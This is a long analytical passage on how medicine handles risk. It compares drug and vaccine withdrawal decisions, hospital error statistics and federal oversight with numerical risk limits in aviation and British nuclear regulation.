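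Within weeks, Biogen reported two cases of PML. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years in a long-term trial, together with another MS drug, and one had died. A patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, had also died of PML after eight doses. Biogen withdrew the drug in February 2005, and the FDA halted the trials.

By the rule of three, a one-year trial of 1,100 patients with no cases of PML could rule out a risk above about 2.7 in 1,000 for that year. But PML usually appears later, so even a much larger one-year trial might have missed most of the risk.

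A search of the trial records found no further cases, and in March 2006 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that the drug was about twice as effective as existing drugs at preventing MS recurrences. The FDA agreed that June. According to its *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information* (2008), the FDA restricted the drug to patients who had not done well enough on other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients also had to discuss the risks with a doctor and join a monitoring programme.

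The programme required staff to go through a checklist before each infusion. If any answer suggested a problem, they needed the prescriber's permission to continue. If they did not return the checklist, Biogen generally sent no more of the drug for that patient. The prescriber also had to reauthorise treatment every six months.

In 2008 two patients in Europe developed PML while taking natalizumab without any other MS drug. The FDA had hoped that taking natalizumab alone would be safer, and still thought it might be. The agency kept the drug on the market and worked with Biogen to change the label.

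By August 2020 there had been 839 confirmed cases of PML, according to Biogen's *Physician Information and Management Guidelines for Patients With Multiple Sclerosis Receiving TYSABRI* (2025). Among patients with symptoms at diagnosis, 73 percent survived, compared with 92 percent of those without symptoms. These figures imply about 205 deaths. The PML deaths after natalizumab's return were fully accepted harm, because regulators knew about the infection and judged the drug worth the risk.

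Doctors can now estimate each patient's risk of PML, which comes from a common virus. About 1 in 10,000 patients without antibodies to the virus develops PML. For patients with high antibody levels, the risk is about 2 in 10,000 in the first year of treatment but 1 in 100 in the sixth. The monitoring programme helped researchers find some of the risk factors, but it is less clear whether it prevented cases, and Jones and Katz end their account of it by asking whether it really helps.

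The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. It went on sale in 1998 and was withdrawn from the American market the following year because it caused intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. According to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the vaccine caused one or two additional cases per 10,000 infants vaccinated. Doctors can often correct the obstruction with an enema of air or fluid, though some infants need surgery. Almost all infants recover fully with prompt treatment.

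Researchers had seen a possible sign of this before approval. In trials of several rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the authorities encouraged doctors to report cases.

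| | Natalizumab | RotaShield |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Patients with MS or Crohn's disease | Healthy infants |
| Other options | Drugs that had not worked well enough or that the patient could not tolerate | Oral rehydration for infants who caught the virus |
| Harm | Brain infection, often fatal | Bowel obstruction, usually treatable |
| Likelihood of harm | From 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 a year, depending on the patient | 1 or 2 in 10,000 |
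| Who accepted the risk | The patient | The parents, for the child |
| Decision | Return with restrictions | Withdrawal |

Natalizumab was the more dangerous product. For patients at the highest risk, its complication is about a hundred times as likely as RotaShield's, and much more often fatal. But it treated people who already had a disabling disease and had no good alternatives left. RotaShield recipients were healthy infants with a low risk of bowel obstruction, and most would never have become seriously ill with rotavirus.

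The CDC gives two reasons for ending the recommendation for RotaShield. Intussusception is serious, and people believed that oral rehydration, which replaces lost fluid and salts, could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. These reasons correspond to the FDA's questions about how severe a harm is and what alternatives exist.

Consent probably mattered too, although the CDC does not mention it. An adult with MS can decide that fewer relapses are worth a small risk of death, while an infant cannot make such a choice. The FDA required patients to agree to the conditions before receiving natalizumab. But consent is not enough for approval, since the agency may refuse a drug that some patients want.

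A simple count of hospital stays might have favoured keeping the vaccine. Rotavirus put about 50,000 Americans in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40, according to the CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. If four million infants a year had received RotaShield, it would have caused 400 to 800 bowel obstructions. Preventing only a tenth of the hospital stays would have kept 5,000 children out of hospital. Those who ended the recommendation seem to have given more weight to injuries from the vaccine than to the illnesses it would have prevented, perhaps because they thought doctors could prevent much of the harm from rotavirus without the vaccine.

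The two cases also involved different decision-makers. The FDA decided whether natalizumab could return to the market. The CDC's vaccine advisers and two medical associations stopped recommending RotaShield, and its manufacturer then withdrew it. The decisions therefore do not show how one regulator would have ranked the two risks.

### Safety problems after approval

Once a drug is in general use, the FDA looks at reports of injuries, medication errors, further trials and findings about similar drugs. It may then add a warning or a restriction. The FDA describes withdrawal of a drug from the market as rare.

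These actions do not necessarily mean the original approval was a mistake. A new warning may describe a harm that no trial of reasonable size could have found. A drug can also become harder to justify, without any new evidence against it, when a safer treatment becomes available.

RotaShield shows how quickly monitoring can work under good conditions. Between December 1998 and June 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine injuries received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Most of the cases occurred within a week of a dose. The system had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. By early July there were 15 reports after RotaShield, and on 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine.

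The reports did not prove that the vaccine was responsible, so the CDC ran two larger studies. In one, researchers compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found that a first dose made the condition 37 times as likely three to seven days later. The other study followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations and found a 30-fold increase over the same few days.

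The CDC attributes the success partly to the kind of injury. Intussusception was easy to recognise, happened soon after vaccination, and was common enough to detect, at about one in 10,000. A harm as rare as the paralysis caused by the oral polio vaccine, about one case for every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, is much harder to investigate. A harm that develops slowly is also hard to detect. Even for RotaShield, doctors and parents reported only about half the cases.

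Researchers tested the next American rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in a trial of 71,725 infants, and the CDC found no statistically significant increase in intussusception (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). Even this trial could not rule out a small risk. If half the infants received the vaccine and it caused one extra case per 10,000, researchers would expect only three or four extra cases in the vaccinated group.

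### The cost of waiting

Larger trials take time, and patients may die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. These deaths are even harder to count than deaths from drug reactions. A doctor may suspect that an approved drug killed a patient, but if someone dies before an effective drug becomes available, the death certificate correctly lists the disease as the cause. An agency that worries about blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

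The drug industry objected to the diabetes limits when the FDA introduced them. Companies would have to test sicker patients for longer. Pink Sheet (2008), a trade publication, quoted the chief financial officer of the drug company Vivus as saying, "That's what kills you in terms of costs and time of development." The FDA expected trials to last at least two years, instead of the usual three to six months.

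Delaying a drug can harm patients as well as cost the company money. Suppose a new diabetes drug reduces cardiovascular events by 10 percent. If a million users would otherwise have 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, a year's delay would mean 2,000 events that the drug could have prevented. Now suppose another drug, with the same number of users and the same baseline rate, increases events by 30 percent and stays on the market for five years before anyone notices the harm. It would cause 30,000 events. Keeping that drug off the market would be worth delaying as many as 15 of the good drugs by a year each.

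The results of the diabetes trials favour the objection. None found an increase in ischaemic events, so the requirement does not appear to have stopped a drug that would have caused more heart attacks. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because companies may have abandoned drugs they expected to fail.

But without the trials, nobody would have known that some of the drugs protect the heart, and doctors could not have chosen them for that reason. The FDA also reduced the delay by letting companies meet the stricter limit after approval. The trial of drugs for irregular heart rhythms showed that doctors' expectations are not a safe substitute for a trial.

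The FDA already takes some of the harm of waiting into account when it accepts more uncertainty about drugs for serious diseases. Patients with multiple sclerosis began receiving natalizumab before researchers had much evidence about its effects beyond two years. Waiting for that evidence would have prevented some brain infections, but patients would have had more relapses in the meantime.

The right balance also depends on where the patients live. Rotavirus killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide at the time. With roughly 130 million births a year, that was about 46 deaths for every 10,000 children born. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those deaths would have saved four or five lives per 10,000 children, while RotaShield would have killed one or two even if every bowel obstruction it caused had been fatal.

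## Whether medicine accepts its errors or only fails to prevent them

The FDA knew that natalizumab would kill some patients, and let it return to the market because it judged the benefit worth the risk. No agency has made a decision like that about hospital errors. Some people argue that American medicine accepts the errors anyway:

1. Hospitals and health agencies know that errors injure and kill many patients.
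2. They have ways to prevent many of these injuries.
3. They do not fully use them.
4. Therefore, they accept the injuries.

Kiani thinks deaths could fall by 90 percent, and in *Fortune* he calls this an outcome "we are choosing, collectively, not to pursue". If he is right, people who cite medicine as a standard of safety can count preventable deaths, as well as unavoidable drug reactions, as harm that medicine accepts.

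### What hospitals know about their own errors

Health agencies have known since at least 1999 that errors kill many patients, though researchers still dispute the number. An individual hospital may know much less about its own patients. At one hospital, researchers found 54 patients with adverse drug events, but staff had reported only three.

Hospitals still miss much of the harm their patients suffer, though the latest federal figures are better than those from 2012. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), nurses and physicians reviewed the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. The Inspector General then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems had captured these cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*,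 154 hospitals replied in 2023, covering 266 of the cases. They had missed 49 percent of those, and the Inspector General could not tell whether they had captured another 16 percent. In 2012, the Inspector General found that hospitals missed 86 percent.

In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, the Inspector General found that hospitals had investigated few of the cases of harm they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. Hospitals also report very little of the harm to outside bodies. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers the 94 cases that hospitals had definitely recorded. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these, and they reported five.

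Hospital staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed cases to be harm and explained them as known complications or side effects, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Several hospitals required staff to report only serious injuries and deaths. Staff agreed that they should have captured 8 percent of the missed cases.

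Treating a complication as normal is often reasonable. Federal reviewers judged that 15 of 18 cases of heavy bleeding related to medication were unpreventable, because the patients had received appropriate care but were too ill to avoid a bleed or recover from one easily. But a familiar side effect can also result from a mistake. Another patient received several drugs, including three opioids, and became unresponsive after surgery for a broken ankle. The reviewers thought less aggressive pain relief would probably have prevented the reaction. If staff dismiss such a case as a known side effect of opioids, nobody will ask whether a smaller dose would have been enough.

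Hospitals therefore know less about their errors than the argument assumes, but they could avoid some of this ignorance. The Harvard researcher David Bates said in CRICO's *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions* that hospitals can now use electronic tools to measure harm across all their patients.

### What hospitals could prevent

Anaesthesia is the best-known example of a specialty that became much safer. The Institute of Medicine reported that about two patients died for every 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s, and about one for every 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, which would be a 40- to 60-fold fall. It credited better monitoring, widely adopted practice guidelines and other systematic ways of reducing errors. Monitoring is especially useful because an unconscious patient cannot say something is wrong, and a lack of oxygen can damage the brain within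 minutes.

The true fall may have been smaller. The figures come from different studies, some from Australia and Britain, so they may not describe comparable patients. Such a low death rate is also hard to measure. A hospital that gives 20,000 anaesthetics a year would expect one death every 10 to 15 years, so researchers need data from many hospitals. Someone also has to decide which deaths the anaesthetic caused. If an elderly man's blood pressure falls during an operation and he dies of a heart attack two days later, some doctors would blame the anaesthetic and others his heart disease. A study that counts deaths due to the anaesthetic alone will find a much lower rate than one that counts every death to which the anaesthetic contributed.

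Death rates also leave out survivors with serious injuries. In the 2018 Medicare sample, an 81-year-old had about an hour of low blood pressure under sedation while doctors replaced a heart valve. Staff restored the patient's pulse after it disappeared, but the patient was left with altered brain function. The reviewers thought this was probably preventable.

Even a tenfold fall in deaths would show that a specialty can greatly reduce the harm it causes. Other specialties may find this harder. A problem with an anaesthetic usually becomes obvious quickly, while a specialist is watching that one patient, but a doctor who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if ever.

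Anaesthesia also causes only a small share of fatal errors. The Institute of Medicine describes a study of 44,603 patients who had surgery at a large medical centre between 1977 and 1990. Of these, 749 died during the same hospital stay, and researchers attributed 7.5 percent of the deaths, or about 56, to error. At two deaths per 10,000, anaesthetics would have killed about nine of the patients.

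Effective precautions already exist for some other injuries. In *Adverse Event Rates Still High Among Hospitalized Patients*, Bates recommends software that helps doctors prescribe safely, and "smart" beds that can reduce falls and pressure ulcers. He says the problem with hospital infections is often that staff don't follow closely enough the precautions their hospital has already adopted.

Kiani writes that Children's Hospital of Orange County adopted all 20 of the practices his foundation recommends, and then had no preventable deaths for more than six years. This is weak evidence that other hospitals could do the same, because Kiani chaired the hospital's quality committee and has an interest in the result, and because a children's hospital has few of the frail, elderly patients who are hardest to protect. It is also hard to know how many deaths the practices prevented without a similar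 hospital for comparison.

There is no known way to prevent many injuries. The reviewers of the 2018 Medicare sample judged 43 percent of the harm preventable and 56 percent unpreventable. They said that about half of the unpreventable cases had occurred although staff followed proper procedures. The Inspector General recommended more research into preventing some of the most common kinds of harm, such as low blood pressure caused by opioids and anaesthesia.

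Reviewers may judge an injury preventable without knowing how to make sure that every patient gets the care that would have prevented it. In one case, a patient's heart slowed dangerously on the way to an X-ray on another floor. The emergency team could not find the patient, who died. A hospital can fix that problem by keeping track of patients when it moves them. In another case, doctors found that an 89-year-old with sepsis needed surgery to remove dead tissue from the small intestine, but they waited five days to operate, and the patient died. Reviewers blamed poor medical judgement, which is much harder to eliminate.

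### Whether hospitals halved their errors

In *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine set a minimum goal of halving medical errors within five years, which would have required errors to fall by about 13 percent each year. Nobody counts errors nationally, so researchers have to judge progress by the number of injuries.

For *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), Landrigan and colleagues had separate teams of nurses from inside and outside each hospital review North Carolina patient records from 2002 to 2007. The internal teams found 588 injuries, or 25.1 per 100 admissions. They estimated that the overall rate fell by only 1 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 6 percent annual fall to a 4 percent rise, and found no significant change in preventable harm.

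The external teams found that preventable harm had fallen by 8 percent a year, or about a third over five years. The confidence interval ran from no change to a fall of 15 percent a year, which does not quite rule out a halving over the five years. But the internal teams' results make a halving unlikely. According to the reviewers, about 63 percent of the harm was preventable, so halving preventable harm would have reduced total harm by roughly 31 percent. The largest fall in total harm within the internal teams' confidence interval was 27 percent over five years.

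The Inspector General's Medicare samples cover a longer period. Reviewers found harm in 27 percent of patients in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Multiplying the cases by the share judged preventable gives about 133 preventable cases among 780 patients in 2008 and 129 among 770 in 2018. If hospitals had halved preventable harm, reviewers using the same standards would have found about 65 in 2018.

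However, the reviewers' standards had changed slightly by 2018. They counted more injuries caused by staff failing to give care. They had also updated the list of warning signs that nurses looked for and the definitions of sepsis and kidney injury. For some injuries, they used fixed limits, such as a particular blood pressure, where they had previously decided as a group.

The patients had changed too. The share of Medicare patients with chronic kidney disease rose from 12.3 to 24.5 percent, though heart failure and ischaemic heart disease became less common. Some of the increase in kidney disease may reflect better diagnosis, but if patients really were sicker, hospitals would have had to improve just to keep the rate of harm steady. The wider definition of harm would also hide some improvement. The Inspector General's office says in its overview *Adverse Events*, last updated in September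 2025, that such changes "preclude a direct comparison" with its earlier work. Federal agencies also report success against particular kinds of harm, including falls that injure patients.

In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), Bates and colleagues reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found 978 adverse events and judged 222 of them preventable. At least one preventable event occurred in 6.8 percent of admissions, and a serious preventable event occurred in 1.0 percent. Seven patients died from adverse events, and one of those deaths was judged preventable, but seven deaths are too few to show a trend.

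| Patients | Records reviewed | Share with harm | Share of harm judged preventable | Mildest harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | About 30,000 discharges | 3.7% | 58% | Longer stay, or disability at discharge |
| North Carolina, 2002–2007 | 2,341 admissions | 18% | 63% | Injury needing extra monitoring or treatment |
| Medicare, October 2008 | 780 patients | 27% | 44% | Temporary harm needing treatment |
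| Medicare, October 2018 | 770 patients | 25% | 43% | Temporary harm needing treatment |
| Massachusetts, 2018 | 2,809 admissions | 23.6% | 22.7% | Injury needing extra monitoring or treatment |

Rates of harm in New York in 1984 and Massachusetts in 2018 can't be reliably compared, because the two studies counted different injuries. The share of patients with an adverse event rose more than sixfold, but mainly because Bates and colleagues included much milder injuries. The rate seems to have halved when preventable events in New York, which affected about 2.1 percent of patients, are compared with serious preventable events in Massachusetts. But Bates and colleagues defined a serious injury as one that required substantial intervention or prolonged recovery, which does not match the New York test.

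The two reviews from 2018 also differ on how much harm was preventable. The Medicare reviewers judged that 13 percent of patients suffered preventable harm, almost twice the Massachusetts figure. Medicare patients are older and sicker, and the reviewers may have been stricter. The Inspector General's own samples show almost no change in the preventable share of harm, but comparing the 2008 Medicare sample with the Massachusetts study would suggest that it fell by half. None of these studies can measure progress precisely, but they give little reason to think that hospitals met the goal, even years late.

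### What the federal government requires

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can put pressure on hospitals through inspections and payments. Its standards require hospitals to monitor adverse events and plan how to prevent them. In 2010 the Inspector General recommended that CMS write guidance to help inspectors check whether hospitals were doing this, and CMS agreed. In 2022 CMS was still considering how to write the guidance, though it said inspectors were already making these checks. According to the Inspector General, the government has since issued new guidance.

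In 2025 the Inspector General recommended that CMS make sure inspectors prioritize the requirement. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and on 19 November the Inspector General closed the recommendation as unimplemented. Other recommendations remained open, including one to agree on a common definition of harm, with updates due from October 2026.

CMS also has two programmes that use payments to discourage harm. The first reduces payments to hospitals with high rates of certain injuries, and the second is meant to stop hospitals from earning more by treating certain injuries that developed during the stay. In the 2018 sample, the first covered only 5 percent of the harm and the second only 2 percent. The first counts infections of surgical wounds only after colon surgery or an abdominal hysterectomy, so it did not count one that followed back surgery. The second relies on hospitals to report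 the injuries in their bills, and they had done so for one of the five cases it should have covered.

When the programmes do not apply, an injury can increase what Medicare pays. The injury to the 81-year-old heart patient may have raised the payment from about $63,000 to just over $111,000. Medicare may therefore have covered much of the cost of the mistake, though the hospital did not necessarily profit, because it also had to treat the injury. CMS agreed in 2022 to broaden the lists of injuries.

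### Whether inaction amounts to acceptance

The evidence partly supports all three premises. Agencies know about the harm, remedies exist for some of it, and hospitals do not always use them. Whether this amounts to acceptance depends on whether someone can accept a harm without deciding to allow it.

There is a good case that medicine fails to prevent its errors but does not accept them. The FDA could say what patients with multiple sclerosis gained in return for the risk of a brain infection, but nobody gains anything when an emergency team cannot find a dying patient. CMS told the Inspector General that preventable harm is "unacceptable", and campaigners such as Kiani want hospitals to prevent nearly all of it. A government can also fail to stop something for decades without agreeing to it. Most large cities have murders every year and could probably prevent some by hiring more police,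 but few people would say the cities accept murder.

The comparison with murder can also support the view that medicine accepts some of its errors. A city council that could afford more police may spend the money on schools instead, knowing that some people will probably die as a result. The council does not approve of murder, but it has decided that preventing a few more murders is not worth the cost. Hospitals make similar choices. Bates said that one issue for them is "simply prioritization", and that hospitals that measure their harm can choose which kinds to focus on. Patients will continue to suffer the kinds that a hospital leaves for later.

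Nobody is responsible for all the harm from medical errors. CMS sets standards and payments, state boards license doctors, and hospitals run their own wards. Each can leave part of the problem to the others, so the same injuries can continue for decades even if everyone involved says they are unacceptable. Patients are no safer than if someone had openly decided to allow the errors, but an open decision would come with reasons that patients could challenge. The persistence of the errors is not itself a reason to think they are justified. Someone who goes into hospital for a hip operation has also not agreed to a preventable infection, whereas patients who took natalizumab had at least agreed to its risks.

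Describing the whole toll as either accepted or unwanted is therefore misleading. In the 2018 Medicare sample, reviewers judged about 167 of the 299 cases of harm unpreventable. Many of these fit the idea of accepted harm fairly well. In one, a 76-year-old with lymphoma needed chemotherapy, which caused a severe rash, diarrhoea and pneumonia, all known complications. The surgeon and the patient, not the FDA, accept the risks of an operation.

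Reviewers judged about 129 of the cases preventable, and blamed poor preventive care for 31 percent of these, or about 40. One immobile patient with chronic diarrhoea developed two pressure injuries because staff did not turn the patient regularly. Nurses know how to prevent many such injuries. If a hospital knows its staff often skip this work and does not give them the time or supervision to do it, it is fair to say that the hospital accepts the injuries in practice. If the managers do not know, they have only failed to prevent the injuries, unless they chose a reporting system that would keep them from finding out.

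Reviewers blamed substandard treatment for 33 percent of the preventable cases, though some of these also involved poor preventive care. A hospital that repeatedly ignores the same dangerous practice arguably accepts the results. But the surgeons who waited five days to operate on the 89-year-old made a mistake about one patient, and no available precaution would reliably have stopped them. Many missed diagnoses are probably similar, because even a hospital that tries hard to prevent them will still have some.

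## Medicine's risk beside the limits set for aviation and nuclear power

Regulators have set numerical limits on the risk from airliners and nuclear plants, but nobody has set one for hospital errors. Comparing them requires converting national death tolls into rates, so the table divides four estimates of preventable hospital deaths by 33.6 million admissions a year and by a population of 340 million.

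| Source of the estimate | Deaths a year | Deaths per admission | Deaths per 10,000 residents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 1 in 1,500 | 0.65 |
| Institute of Medicine, lower figure | 44,000 | 1 in 760 | 1.3 |
| Institute of Medicine, upper figure | 98,000 | 1 in 340 | 2.9 |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 1 in 130 | 7.4 |

The lowest estimate comes from reviews of patients who died, and the others mostly from reviews of admissions, so the rates are as uncertain as the totals used to calculate them. The rates are also averages, and a healthy woman giving birth in hospital has a much lower risk than a patient in intensive care.

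### The aviation limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines other industries' limits to see how AI companies might set their own. It reports that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since replaced the 1988 circular that the paper cites with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure is now one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, according to Lectromec's *Principles of EWIS System Safety*. The strictest legal category is the "extremely improbable" failure, which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as one that nobody expects during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000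 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6 percent chance of ever happening to any of them.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion limit comes from the aim of having fewer than one fatal accident caused by an airplane's systems in every 10 million flight-hours. If a large airplane has about 100 possible failures that could each cause such an accident, each failure can account for only a hundredth of that total, or one accident in a billion flight-hours.

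By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate by flying the airplane would take three billion flight-hours without a failure, so manufacturers calculate it from the reliability of the parts. The calculation can be wrong if a part fails without anyone noticing. Suppose two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the airplane crashes only if both have failed. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if the first part can fail unnoticed and mechanics inspect it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 percent of the time, and the risk of a crash will be about 50 times the limit. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), hidden failures like this had contributed to accidents and other incidents, and the earlier rules allowed the agency to certify airplanes vulnerable to them. Manufacturers must now limit the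 likelihood of a hidden failure combining with a second failure.

The limit of one in a billion is therefore a calculation, made in advance, about one fault in an airplane's equipment. It does not cover a pilot who makes a mistake with equipment that works. The hospital rates are estimates of deaths that have already happened, from mistakes of every kind. Comparing 1 in 1,500 with one in a billion to conclude that hospitals are hundreds of thousands of times too dangerous would be misleading.

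Actual accident rates make a fairer comparison. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) puts the rate of catastrophic accidents in commercial aviation at about one in a million. If that means one per million departures, the usual measure for airlines, then even on the lowest estimate of preventable deaths, a hospital admission is more than 600 times as likely to end in one as a flight is to end in a catastrophic accident.

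The gap depends heavily on the unit, however. If a flight lasts two hours and a hospital stay lasts five days, an hour in hospital is only about 11 times as dangerous as an hour in flight. Amalberti and colleagues warn that industries tend to choose units that make them comfortable with their own risks. The trip and the stay are probably the better units here, because people fly to get somewhere and stay in hospital to get well, not to spend a certain number of hours there.

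### The nuclear limits

British nuclear inspectors use limits on the risk that one person will die in a year. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for a member of the public and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The draft takes these figures from older British guidance. The consultation on it closed on 18 September, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

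| Limit | What it applies to | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | One kind of catastrophic equipment failure on an airliner | Flight-hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | Death of a worker; unacceptable above this | Person per year |
| 1 in 10,000 | Death of a member of the public; unacceptable above this | Person per year |
| 1 in a million | Death of a worker or a member of the public; broadly acceptable below this | Person per year |
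| 1 in 100,000 | An accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more; unacceptable above this | Site per year |

Koessler and colleagues give the limits for the public "per plant-year", but the limits apply to the yearly risk to a person, not to a plant. This makes them easier to compare with medicine than the aviation limit is. Spread over the whole population, the lowest estimate of preventable hospital deaths is 0.65 per 10,000 people a year, just under the level that ONR treats as unacceptable for the public. The other three estimates are above that level, and even the lowest is 65 times the level ONR treats as broadly acceptable.

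But ONR wants to protect the people most exposed to a plant, and a population average would hide their risk. In medicine, the most exposed people are the patients. Someone admitted to hospital once in a year has a 6.6 in 10,000 risk of dying from a mistake on the lowest estimate, which is well above the limit for the public but below the limit for nuclear workers. On the Institute of Medicine's upper figure, the same patient's risk is almost three times the workers' limit. The comparison is rough because ONR's accident limit covers one site, whereas the hospital figures cover every mistake a patient might meet, and because many of the patients who died had less time left to live than a typical neighbour of a nuclear plant.

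Medicine has no equivalent of the limit on accidents that kill 100 or more people. Its patients die one at a time, and Amalberti and colleagues point out that people give less weight to scattered deaths, even when there are many, than to rare accidents that kill many people at once. ONR treats a site as unacceptable if it would have such an accident more than once every 100,000 years. A site exactly at that limit, with 100 deaths in each accident, would kill an average of one person every thousand years.

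### Tolerable risk

ONR describes a risk to the public as tolerable when it falls between the two limits. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that society is generally willing to live with such a risk to secure certain benefits. A broadly acceptable risk, by contrast, is like those most people take when they cross a road or travel by train.

British law requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a plant operator must ask what more it could do even after the risk reaches a tolerable level. Whether or not it can afford a safety measure, the operator may refuse it only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

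The law does not define gross disproportion. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that an operator could decline a measure to protect the public only if it cost more than about twice its benefit when the risk was low, or about ten times when the risk was higher. Suppose a new valve would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening during the life of the plant and would kill 50 people. On average, the valve saves a twentieth of a life. If a life is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000, and with a factor of ten the operator must install the valve unless it costs more than £1 million. ONR accepts such calculations only in support of other arguments.

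The duty applies at every level of risk, even below 1 in a million, although inspectors spend little time on risks that small. The limits have no legal force. An old plant may keep running above the unacceptable level if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors will still want a plan to reduce it, and without one they may consider closing the plant. Similarly, according to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a tolerable risk in spaceflight becomes acceptable only when the applicant has clearly shown that doing more is not reasonably practicable.

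ONR notes that the duty binds every employer in Great Britain, which must include hospitals. If it were applied strictly, many of the injuries in the American Medicare sample would count as breaches. A hospital that left an immobile patient to develop pressure injuries would have to show that the effort of turning the patient regularly was grossly disproportionate to the harm it would have prevented, which seems hard to do.

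Nuclear regulators are now under pressure to be less cautious. A British taskforce has made 47 recommendations for making nuclear projects faster and cheaper, including clearer rules on which risks are tolerable, according to The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform*. The UK government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to its *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to stop requiring that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports. The commission thought this wording had led to excessive caution, but it did not claim to have found a dose below which radiation is harmless. The argument resembles the one about drug trials, because delaying a power station also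 has downsides.

### What keeps hospitals from becoming as safe as airlines

Amalberti and colleagues doubted that hospitals could match airlines' safety just by copying their checklists and incident reporting. They compared medicine with several industries to look for traits that distinguished the safer ones. They concluded that the safest industries had given up things that doctors and patients value.

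One difference between medicine and aviation is that medicine lets experts attempt whatever they think possible, while airlines do not let even a skilled pilot take off in conditions outside the limits. Mountaineers have the same freedom as doctors, and those who have climbed more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres have a risk of death of more than 1 in 30, although they are among the best climbers in the world. The most ambitious operations, such as repairs of complex heart defects in children, have a risk of around 1 in 100.

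Safe industries also make workers interchangeable and limit how far each can act alone. Passengers do not mind if the airline changes the captain at the last minute. Patients mostly feel the same about anaesthetists, whose work is highly standardised, but they often choose their surgeon and expect the choice to affect the result. A healthy patient's risk of death is close to 1 in a million from an anaesthetic and nearer 1 in 10,000 from surgery.

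The two remaining barriers appear once a field is fairly safe. The first is that managers and professionals may add precautions that protect themselves from blame but move the danger elsewhere, so senior leaders have to judge the effect on the whole system. In France, after transfusions infected many patients with HIV, new controls made blood much safer. But they made donating more difficult, frightened donors stayed away, and doctors used less blood. Severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared, began to return. The second barrier is that rules can accumulate until nobody knows which ones work. European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, rules and guidance documents a year, although the accident rate had not fallen for years.

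The ranking of specialties and industries is more convincing than the explanation for it. Amalberti and colleagues compared only a few industries, which differ in many other ways. Anaesthesia for healthy patients may be safer than surgery because the task is easier to standardise, so making surgeons interchangeable would not necessarily make surgery as safe. Their figure of 1 in 10,000 for health care as a whole is lower than any rate per admission calculated above, perhaps because one admission includes many procedures. They wrote that they were interested in the relative order, not exact values.

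They did not expect all of medicine to become as safe as flying. They suggested dividing it into two tiers, with a standard of 1 in 100,000 or better for blood transfusion, radiotherapy and routine anaesthesia, and about 1 in 10,000 for surgical wards and intensive care. Patients who wanted aggressive treatment for a dangerous disease would have to accept more risk, including more errors.

### Whether medicine should be allowed more risk

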